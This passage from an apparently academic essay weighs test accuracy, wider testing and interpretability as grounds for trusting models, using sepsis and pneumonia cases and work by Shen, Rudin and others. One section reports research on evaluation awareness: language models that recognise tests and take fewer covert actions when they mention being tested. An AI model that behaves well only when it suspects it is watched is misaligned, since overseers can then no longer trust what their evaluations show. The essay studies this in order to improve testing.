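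Researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63; guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports that this was substantially worse than Epic's own figure. Other outside tests produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would do well at another.

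Epic's calculations were correct, but one of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't capture what matters to doctors and patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

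Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these problems, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The lower two rows of the table show the results when each health system sets the alert threshold so that the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

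| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version's AUC in the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of the second version had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. This supports testing, since outside researchers found a bad model and later confirmed that its replacement was better. But a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get very different results, and in all four systems about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis.

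The AUC also depends on what the researchers count as a prediction. Emory's AUC of 0.90 comes from counting each hospital visit once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the AUC falls to 0.76 if each score counts as a separate prediction of sepsis during the stay. A doctor who has to respond to alerts throughout the day might find the second number more relevant.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

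The problems so far have come from the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that test accuracy can also fail to distinguish between models trained on the same data in the same way. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out cases. The process returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily, and developers can't tell from the test score which one they have.

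To demonstrate this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the model's starting parameters. They then gave all 50 stress tests, which use cases chosen to probe a particular weakness. The standard deviation in the last column shows how much the 50 models' results varied.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
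|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The models scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A model's score on ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its score on any of the altered photographs.

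Medical models showed the same pattern less clearly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also differed in how well they did on some skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation, and the researchers call these results exploratory.

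The averages in the table fall by much more than the models differ from one another, so the choice of seed mattered less than the change in the photographs. A larger model was more accurate on the ordinary test (86.2%) and on every stress test, including the one with pixelated photographs (55.5%). Test accuracy can therefore help people choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it is much less useful for choosing between models with nearly equal scores, which is often the choice developers face.

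With the discussion messages, unlike in underspecification, using the header words raised test accuracy, so the test favoured the faulty model. D'Amour and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem, a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model that ignored them would do worse on the test. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a more extreme case, in which a classifier could use an object's shape or its colour, and colour matched the correct label in 98% of the training cases. The classifier's accuracy approached 99% on the training data but fell to 14% on new data in which the link between colour and label was reversed. A classifier that used only shape stayed at about 85% on both. The simulation shows that a model can score higher because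 it has learned to use the wrong feature, although few real changes are as drastic as a complete reversal.

### Errors that cost different amounts

Even when the test cases are perfectly representative, accuracy can favour the wrong model, because it gives a missed emergency the same weight as a false alarm. Suppose a hospital can choose between models A and B, and 50 of its 1,000 patients are ill. The last column describes a useless model that labels every patient healthy.

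| | Model A | Model B | Calls everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1 | 400 | 95 | 500 |

Model A is more accurate, but it misses four in five of the people who are ill. Model B finds nine in ten of them, yet its accuracy is no higher than that of the useless model. The last row uses the formula

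total cost = (misses × cost of a miss) + (false alarms × cost of a false alarm)

Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. The hospital doesn't need to know the exact weights to choose between A and B. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does c, the total harm is 40c for model A and 5c + 45 for model B. The two are equal when c is 45/35, or about 1.3, so B is better whenever a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If a flag led straight to dangerous surgery, a false alarm might be worse than a miss, and A would be better.

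Real cases can be more extreme. At Michigan, 4.1% of the visits that Wong and colleagues analysed involved sepsis. At the threshold in the earlier table, the second Epic model flagged 60% of these visits and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the rest, giving it an accuracy of about 82%. A model that never raised an alert would be 96% accurate but miss every case of sepsis. For this reason, medical researchers usually report misses and false alarms separately.

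The choice of measure matters outside medicine too. Roth found that changing the measure altered which model scored best on 31% of the datasets. A developer who reports only accuracy has decided which errors matter, perhaps without noticing.

### Goals missing from the labels

Most measures of performance, including those that weight some errors more heavily than others, use only a model's predictions and the correct labels. Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when such measures don't capture their real goals. A company that uses a model to choose whom to hire wants productive employees, but it also wants its decisions to be ethical and legal. It may have records of which past employees were productive, but not of which rejections were fair. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem with websites that recommend articles. A model that promotes clickbait may predict clicks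 very accurately and still drive readers away in the long run.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. A hospital with only 100 test patients is uncertain about its classifier's accuracy, but it can calculate a margin of error and reduce it by testing more patients. Incompleteness means that the problem statement leaves something out, and more data of the same kind won't supply it. In one of their examples, a clinical system recommends the treatment that best controls cholesterol, without considering whether patients are likely to stick to it. Testing the system on more records of cholesterol levels wouldn't reveal this omission.

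Using a model can also change what its labels mean. Lipton points out that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, although this makes them no more able to repay a loan. Testing the model on data from before people learned to do this would overstate how reliable it is now.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the standard medical example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model. But another program, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

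The rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would withhold the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

Test accuracy could not have revealed the danger. The labels recorded whether patients died after the care they received, while the hospital needed to know whether they would die without it. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care but 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them will be accurate on any test set drawn from the hospital's records. If the developers corrected its prediction to 20%, its test score would get worse.

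The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, although they could not read it to check. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low risk if they too had received more intensive treatment. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

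That caution could also do harm, because a less accurate model may misjudge more patients in other ways. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues showed that caution can sometimes be exercised without giving up accuracy. They used a type of model that gives each fact about a patient its own graph of risk, adds up the values from the graphs, and includes a few terms for pairs of facts. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method whose models are hard to read. This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could find the graph for asthma and delete or redraw it.

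Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what people use the model for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, which is what the labels record. The insurer should therefore trust the unrepaired model and the doctor should not, even though its test score is the same for both.

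### What better tests would leave unsolved

A defender of testing can accept all these examples and reply that they call for better tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. Developers can measure accuracy separately for different groups, such as the patients on each ward. They can test the model on cases that differ from the training data in a known way, such as records from another hospital. They can also change one detail of a case, such as the patient's room number, and check that the prediction stays the same. If they also weight each error by how serious it is, they will have answered much of the argument against accuracy.

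The reply works best for the problem of unequal errors. Weighting errors by their seriousness would lead the hospital to choose model B, provided that someone decides how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. Doctors, patients and managers may disagree about that, but they would disagree even if they fully understood the model. But weighting doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Tran and Aygun (2026), in *WisdomNet*, point out that if a missed case is unacceptable, an expert still has to check everyone the model has cleared. They propose models that give no prediction when uncertainty is high, and report that this reduced errors to zero in their tests, with about 10% of cases left unclassified. Whether those results hold in practice depends on whether the test cases resemble the ones the model will be used on.

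Better test sets also solve much of the problem of unrepresentative data, as the outside tests of the sepsis model show. But developers have to know which differences to test for. Ribeiro and colleagues collected web pages because they already knew that the discussion messages contained misleading clues. Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by forecasting a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on data where a misleading clue was strongly linked to the label, but did much better when the groups in the data had no such link. A hospital would most need the forecasts when such a link exists.

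A model that relies on a misleading clue may be hard to fix even after the clue is found. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers retrained two models that answer questions about images, using examples in which the usual clues were misleading. As they used more of these examples, the models did better on similar cases but worse on ordinary ones. A single accuracy figure for both kinds of case would hide that trade-off.

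The pneumonia model is the hardest case for the reply, because the necessary labels barely exist. To measure how asthma patients fare without intensive treatment, a hospital would have to withhold it from some of them, which would be unethical. A tester could instead add asthma to a patient's record and see whether the predicted risk goes down. This would expose the fault without anyone reading the model. But the tester would have to think of checking asthma first, and would need medical knowledge that the labels don't contain to recognise that the lower risk was wrong.

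The researchers in the 1990s knew about the asthma pattern only because the rule-learning program happened to find it. That program found no rules about chest pain or heart disease. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned that these conditions lower risk too. Nobody recognised the problem until the newer, readable model showed the same patterns about two decades later.

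## Whether trust needs understanding or only wider testing

Some people want many more tests of how a model behaves before trusting it, while others want people to understand how it reaches its answers, at least when mistakes have serious consequences. Neither side defends relying on a single accuracy figure, and both can cite the pneumonia case. A readable model let people see patterns that nobody had thought to test for, but a tester who had thought of them could have exposed them by changing a few patient records.

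### Trust as a prediction about behaviour

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes the most formal case for testing. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, a function that turns input data into output data. A tool has no motives, so a person deciding whether to trust it only needs to predict what it will do. As in Jacovi and colleagues' account, the person must first state a contract. Shen's contracts specify which cases they cover, which tasks measure the model's behaviour on those cases, and what result counts as success. A hospital's contract might cover patients on its geriatric ward and require at least 90% of predictions to be correct.

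The model's trustworthiness for that contract is then

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

Here f is the model, D is the distribution of cases the contract covers, T is the set of tasks, and S equals 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. B is the evidence about the model's behaviour. The expression is the probability that the model will satisfy the contract, given that evidence. It is a subjective probability, so a vendor and a doctor who have seen different evidence can reasonably disagree.

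Suppose that, before testing, the hospital considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely for the classifier's accuracy on the ward. If the classifier is right about 19 of 20 ward patients, the probability that its true accuracy is at least 90% is about 64%. If it is right about 95 of 100, the probability rises to about 95%, although the observed accuracy is 95% in both cases.

Shen calls a piece of evidence, together with the conclusion it supports, a behaviour certificate. A test score can be one, as can a mathematical proof that a model's design makes it ignore the order of its inputs. Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows, whether it bears on the contract, and whether people can understand it. A proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance. In this scheme, an explanation of a model matters only for what it implies about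 behaviour. In one of Shen's examples, finding that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by detecting spoons is useful because it implies that the classifier will miss sauce without a spoon.

### The ladder of access

Shen then asks how much access to a model people need before they can judge it.

| Level | Access | What a person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know the model exists | Nothing |
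| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only in limited ways | What its inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see how it works | What it has learned and how it decides |

Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient, and level 3 therefore unnecessary, because contracts concern behaviour and a person who can run the model on any input can measure any behaviour. Understanding a model's workings without being able to run it may be enough if the model is simple. But programmers test complicated programs even after reading all the code, and some questions about how certain programs behave can only be answered by running them. Shen concludes that on many real problems running the model is necessary and understanding it is not sufficient. The paper's subtitle omits the qualification about "many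 real problems".

The argument for sufficiency follows almost directly from the definitions, but it leaves out a practical difficulty. Running a model produces its predictions without showing whether they are right. A hospital could have run the old pneumonia network on every asthma patient in the country without learning how many of them would die at home. Shen allows for cases like this, where people lack suitable data or a clear contract and have to infer the model's behaviour from related evidence. That leaves open which evidence is best, and some of the best may come from inside the model.

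Shen grants interpretability several advantages. It needs less data, because a person who can follow a model's reasoning can think of realistic cases that would break it before collecting any. It also helps when the contract is vague, since someone may recognise that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. Above all, it is good at showing that a model is untrustworthy. Noticing the spoons is enough to show that the chocolate sauce classifier is flawed, but even dozens of reassuring discoveries would not establish that a model performs well. The asthma pattern and the text classifier that relied on "Posting" fit this account, since people found both faults by looking inside a model.

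Shen also thinks interpretability has drawbacks. A post-hoc explanation creates a second problem of trust, because people must decide whether to believe it. And a readable model that meets the contract less often than a black box is less trustworthy.

### The analogy with medicines

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes an argument based on this history, then opposes it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that accuracy should come before explanation in medical AI. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect other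 benefits for patients. If an interpretable classifier missed ten more emergencies a year than a black box, those ten patients would be worse off so that their doctors could understand the classifier.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) places this argument within evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above other single studies and gives little weight to reasoning from biological mechanisms. The history of breast cancer surgery supports that ranking. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. A doctor who understands a classifier's reasoning and finds it plausible could be making the same kind of mistake.

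London requires much more than a good test score. In a randomised trial, a hospital would assign some patients to doctors who use the classifier and others to doctors who don't, and compare their outcomes. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthma patients home and counting how many died. Drug developers run laboratory and animal tests before they give a new drug to patients. Inspecting a model could serve a similar purpose before a trial, but so could running it on altered records.

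Grote objects that a model's trial results do not carry over to new settings the way a drug's do. If a drug trial includes all the relevant kinds of patients, doctors often assume that the effect will hold outside the trial, but a model's performance can drop in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that beat specialists during development. When it was used in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting meant that it could not grade many of the photographs.

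The results for Epic's sepsis model support Grote's objection, but the objection is mainly a reason to repeat the tests in each hospital. A hospital can run a classifier on last year's patients without putting them at risk, which it can't do with a drug. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Transparency can still show people which changes to worry about. Researchers found that many models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Anyone who knew that a model relied on shoulder position would expect it to do worse in a hospital that positions its patients differently.

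### Computational reliabilism

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend black boxes on broader grounds than trial results. They build on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the computational version to forensic evidence, calls an algorithm reliable if it consistently produces scientifically valid outputs, and tolerates occasional errors. People look for signs of reliability in how developers built, tested and maintained the algorithm. Grote lists Durán and Jongsma's four:

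- verification and validation, which check that the software does what its developers intended and that its results match reality
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when conditions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

A hospital could use these to judge its classifier without following any of its calculations. The classifier's history of use is especially valuable because it includes problems that no tester anticipated. But a new model has no history, and an update can make the old record irrelevant.

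Grote considers the conditions too vague to apply, since they don't specify how robust or accurate a medical model must be. The formal definition doesn't help much, because it requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If a hospital replaced a classifier that was right 50% of the time with one that was right 55%, the new one could count as reliable. Computational reliabilism is therefore a useful list of things to check, but someone still has to decide how well a model must do on each.

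### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin responds that people seldom have to choose between a model that works and one they can understand. Because she thinks explanations of black boxes always fall short, she wants high-stakes decisions to use models that need no separate explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for the field, that make it easier to understand. The hospital might limit its classifier to five questions, or require that worse kidney function never lower a patient's predicted risk.

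Developers can build such preferences into training by looking for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

The loss measures the model's error on training case zᵢ. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, for example by one for each extra rule. C sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a simpler model, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

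The formula seems to imply a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and colleagues accept a trade-off between accuracy and extreme brevity, but they deny that there is one for interpretability in general. In real projects, developers train a model, look for problems, correct the data and train again. They find more problems when they can see what the model has learned, so a readable model may end up more accurate.

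Rudin and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret and can require over 130 inputs. They say typing errors in the inputs to such black boxes may have added years to people's prison time. Yet COMPAS seems no more accurate than a small decision tree that uses only a couple of facts about the defendant. The 2015 pneumonia study also supports their view, since its readable model scored slightly higher than random forests.

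Rudin and colleagues say that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust", which may be a decision to distrust. They also think interpretability is probably unnecessary when little is at stake, as in advertising, or when people can easily check the output, as when software outlines the chambers of a heart on a scan.

### Sets of almost equally accurate models

The general argument against the trade-off concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. It contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one:

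R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε}

F is the collection of models under consideration, and ε is the loss of accuracy people will accept. If the best model is wrong on 6% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on 7% or less. D'Amour and colleagues warned that models with nearly equal scores can behave differently in use. Rudin sees an advantage in having many such models, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that people can read.

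Suppose there are a million candidate models, of which 1,000 are readable, and readable models are as likely as the rest to be accurate. If one candidate in a hundred is in the Rashomon set, the set should contain about ten readable models. If only one in a million is, the chance that the set contains a readable model is about 0.1%.

The argument therefore depends on the set being large and on readable models having a fair chance of belonging to it. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object that Rudin has not shown either to be true in every field. They add that even if a readable model exists, it may take too long to find. Even for decision trees, no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

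Crook and colleagues also think that some fields contain patterns too complex for any readable model to use. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for recognising images and processing language, but neural networks that learned their own features then did much better. Rudin and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish tables, in which each column means something by itself, such as age or number of past strokes, from raw data such as pixels and words. Most methods predict about equally well from tables, but neural networks have an advantage on raw data. For images, Rudin and colleagues recommend networks with readable parts.

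Grote discusses such a network for judging breast lesions. Radiologists had marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the network compares each new image with typical examples it has learned. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. But Grote notes that it is unclear how well an unrestricted network would have done, so we can't tell from this result how much the readable parts reduced accuracy.

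So whether there is a trade-off depends on the data. For a table of hospital admission data, Rudin is probably right that a readable model can do about as well as a black box, and developers should at least try one. The claim is much less plausible for tasks that need a large language model, which nobody knows how to build in a readable form.

Crook and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison would give the people explaining a black box as much time as the people designing a readable model. They are more hopeful than Rudin about post-hoc explanations, because researchers can test how faithfully the explanations reflect the model and discard the methods that fail. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors more accurate when they work with AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that experts should verify predictions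 against real outcomes instead of explaining black boxes to win users' trust, but it also supports models that are readable from the start.

### From accurate predictions to better care

Hatherley and colleagues defend readable models even when they are less accurate. A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly, and doctors may ignore a system they can't follow. Some doctors also want something other than maximum accuracy. Some pathologists in a 2019 study, for example, wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would interpret themselves.

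Suppose doctors working alone are right for 90% of patients, a black box for 96% and a readable model for 94%. If the doctors follow the black box for half of their patients and rely on their own judgement for the rest, they will be right for 93%. If they follow the readable model for nine patients in ten, they will be right for 93.6%. The less accurate model leads to slightly better decisions, provided that the doctors follow each model for a typical mix of patients. Hatherley and colleagues borrow London's phrase to say that always putting accuracy first may be a lethal prejudice too.

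The figures in this example are invented, and the result reverses if doctors follow both models equally often. Hatherley and colleagues have a good argument against choosing a model by its test accuracy. Their argument is weaker against London, who wants trials that measure what happens to patients, because such trials would include the effect of doctors ignoring the model. If patients did better with the black box anyway, a hospital would have little reason to prefer the readable model on these grounds.

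### Models that can recognise a test

Language models create a difficulty for the behavioural side that ordinary classifiers do not, because they can behave well in test conversations and badly in real ones if the two look different. This can happen even if, as Shen assumes, software is deterministic and has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. Under that assumption, a tester can see exactly what a user would get, but only by giving the model the same input.

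Research in 2025 and 2026 found that language models can often tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's family of models the newest did best. Some of this performance may reflect the mix of records, because about 76% of the test records were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A model that labelled every chat a test would have an AUC of about 0.6. The study also asked the models directly, so it doesn't show how often they make the distinction unprompted.

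There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, though recognising one does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models' safety-related behaviour changed after researchers altered the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned being tested, and more when researchers suppressed such reasoning. A test could also make a model look less safe than it is, because, as Li and colleagues note, the model may behave badly if it treats the situation as a simulation without real consequences.

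This is a form of distribution shift, but more tests may not reveal it. If a classifier does badly on the geriatric ward, testing it on patients from that ward will expose the problem, but if a language model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, adding more tests that it recognises will only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

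More realistic tests should help. The UK's AI Security Institute compares its tests with records of its own staff using a coding assistant to find what gives a test away. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some clues may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models, so the task itself is evidence of a test. Shen's claim that running a model is sufficient holds if testers can reproduce real use exactly, but they often can't do so for the most dangerous situations.

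### What interpretability can add so far

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness inside a model instead of relying on its answers. Heidari and colleagues did this with six open-weight models. They gave each model 16 pairs of short prompts, telling it in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They calculated a direction from the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt, then measured how far other prompts pushed the activity along that direction. This measure separated test questions from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model.

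The models' written responses revealed much less. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it was treating the question as a test. The internal measure also did not reliably predict which responses would contain such a sign. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. A reader who relied on the written text could therefore miss an influence on the model, as with the hints in Chen's experiments.

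These measurements are still too crude to certify that a model is safe. With an AUC of 0.7, the method ranks three in ten pairs of prompts in the wrong order. The test questions also differed from the real conversations in subject and style, so the measure may partly reflect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise a test in other ways.

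A more promising use is to change the internal signal and run the test again. If a model behaves worse when researchers weaken the signal, its original score was probably too favourable. This experiment requires access to the inside of the model, which Shen's level 2 doesn't allow. But nobody has to understand the whole model, and the evidence still comes from its behaviour. The method can also disturb more than its target. When Heidari and colleagues changed the signal too strongly, one model returned empty responses.

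### A finding that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about what people gain from seeing inside a model. Researchers could test this by planting faults in some of a set of models and giving the whole set to two teams with equal time and money. Both teams could run the models as often as they liked, but only one could also inspect and alter their workings. Each team would predict how every model would behave in real use, and the researchers would check the predictions.

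If the second team did no better, Shen would be right in practice as well as in principle. If it repeatedly found serious faults that the first team missed, testing alone would not be enough for models of that kind. The result could easily differ between a hospital classifier and a language model, so the experiment should include both. Some of the faults would have to stay hidden whenever the model could detect a test, because both sides already agree that wider testing can find many of the others.

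## Which other criteria for trust have been proposed and how they are measured

Whether people test a model or look inside it, they have to decide what they are checking for. A hospital that wants a fair classifier, for example, must define fairness before anyone can measure it in a test or spot a violation by reading the model. Researchers and public bodies have proposed many criteria for trust besides accuracy. Some have exact formulas and others only a one-sentence explanation, and a model that improves on one criterion may get worse on another.

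### Four lists of criteria

Lipton listed five aims people have when they ask for interpretable models, and Doshi-Velez and Kim named seven properties that interpretability might help people check. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) later listed seven requirements written by its expert group, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

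| Concern | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | European Commission | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working safely when conditions change | Transferability | Reliability; robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Fair treatment | Fair and ethical decisions | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
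| Personal data | – | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Cause and effect | Causality | Causality | – | – |
| Help for the user | Informativeness | Usability | – | – |
| People's confidence | Trust | Trust | – | – |
| Openness and explanation | – | – | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Responsibility for outcomes | – | – | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
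| Human control | – | – | Human agency and oversight | – |
| Society and the environment | – | – | Societal and environmental well-being | – |

Transferability means performing well in conditions unlike those of the test. Doshi-Velez and Kim use causality to mean that if someone changed an input in the real world, the outcome would change as the model predicts. A pneumonia model that links asthma with lower risk fails this criterion, since developing asthma would not lower a patient's risk. Lipton illustrates informativeness with a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but without the reasons the student can't combine the advice with what she already knows.

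All four lists include fairness and some form of robustness, and three include privacy. Lipton, like Doshi-Velez and Kim, treats understanding a model as a way to check the other criteria. The public bodies instead make explanation a separate criterion, and NIST calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. A black box that passed every test of fairness, privacy and robustness would therefore meet most of the researchers' criteria but not all of NIST's.

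The official lists also mix properties of a model with properties of the people who make and run it. Suppose two hospitals use identical copies of a classifier, but only one keeps records of its decisions and lets patients challenge them. Only that hospital meets the European Commission's accountability requirement, which includes auditing and access to redress. The Commission's guidelines also ask for transparent business models, which are not a property of the classifier. NIST acknowledges that accountability and transparency also concern the processes around a system. *Know Your Model (KYM)* (Roszel, Hilger and colleagues, 2021) goes further by including professional responsibility among its eight principles, which covers the developers' intentions, abilities and integrity.

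The maker matters too, since a patient harmed by a wrong label needs someone to complain to. But a certificate that covers properties of both the classifier and its maker can mislead a buyer. If one hospital copies another's "trustworthy" classifier, it gets the classifier's robustness but not the other hospital's complaints office.

The choice of criteria for trust is partly political. According to a later notice on the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is still working on the revision. The European guidelines require systems to foster diversity and to be environmentally friendly, so the two lists of criteria may soon have less in common.

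### Measures for five of the criteria

Many classifiers calculate a probability before they return a label, and doctors may want to know whether they can take that probability at face value. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, among the patients to whom the model gives a 30% risk, about 30% develop the complication. This is a property of the model, unlike calibrated trust, which is a property of the person using it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the cases into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the stated and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps:

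ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in b − stated rate in b|

Here n is the number of cases and n_b the number in bin b. The hospital's classifier might have these results on its 1,000 test patients:

| Stated risk | Patients | Developed the complication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 8 (1%) | 1 point |
| 30% | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 88 (88%) | 2 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 percentage points. If the classifier labels only the last row "high risk", it makes 8 + 40 + 12 = 60 errors, so its accuracy is again 94%. The ECE is small even though the predicted risk is off by 10 percentage points for the middle group, where doctors most need guidance. A calibrated model can also be useless. For example, a model that gave every patient the overall risk of 13.6% would have an ECE of zero.

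*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) includes ECE among its tests, but ECE can be difficult to measure on a language model because it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. People who run an open-weight model themselves can see these probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model may reveal only some of them.

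To find out whether a model serves some people badly, testers can calculate accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / cases in g)

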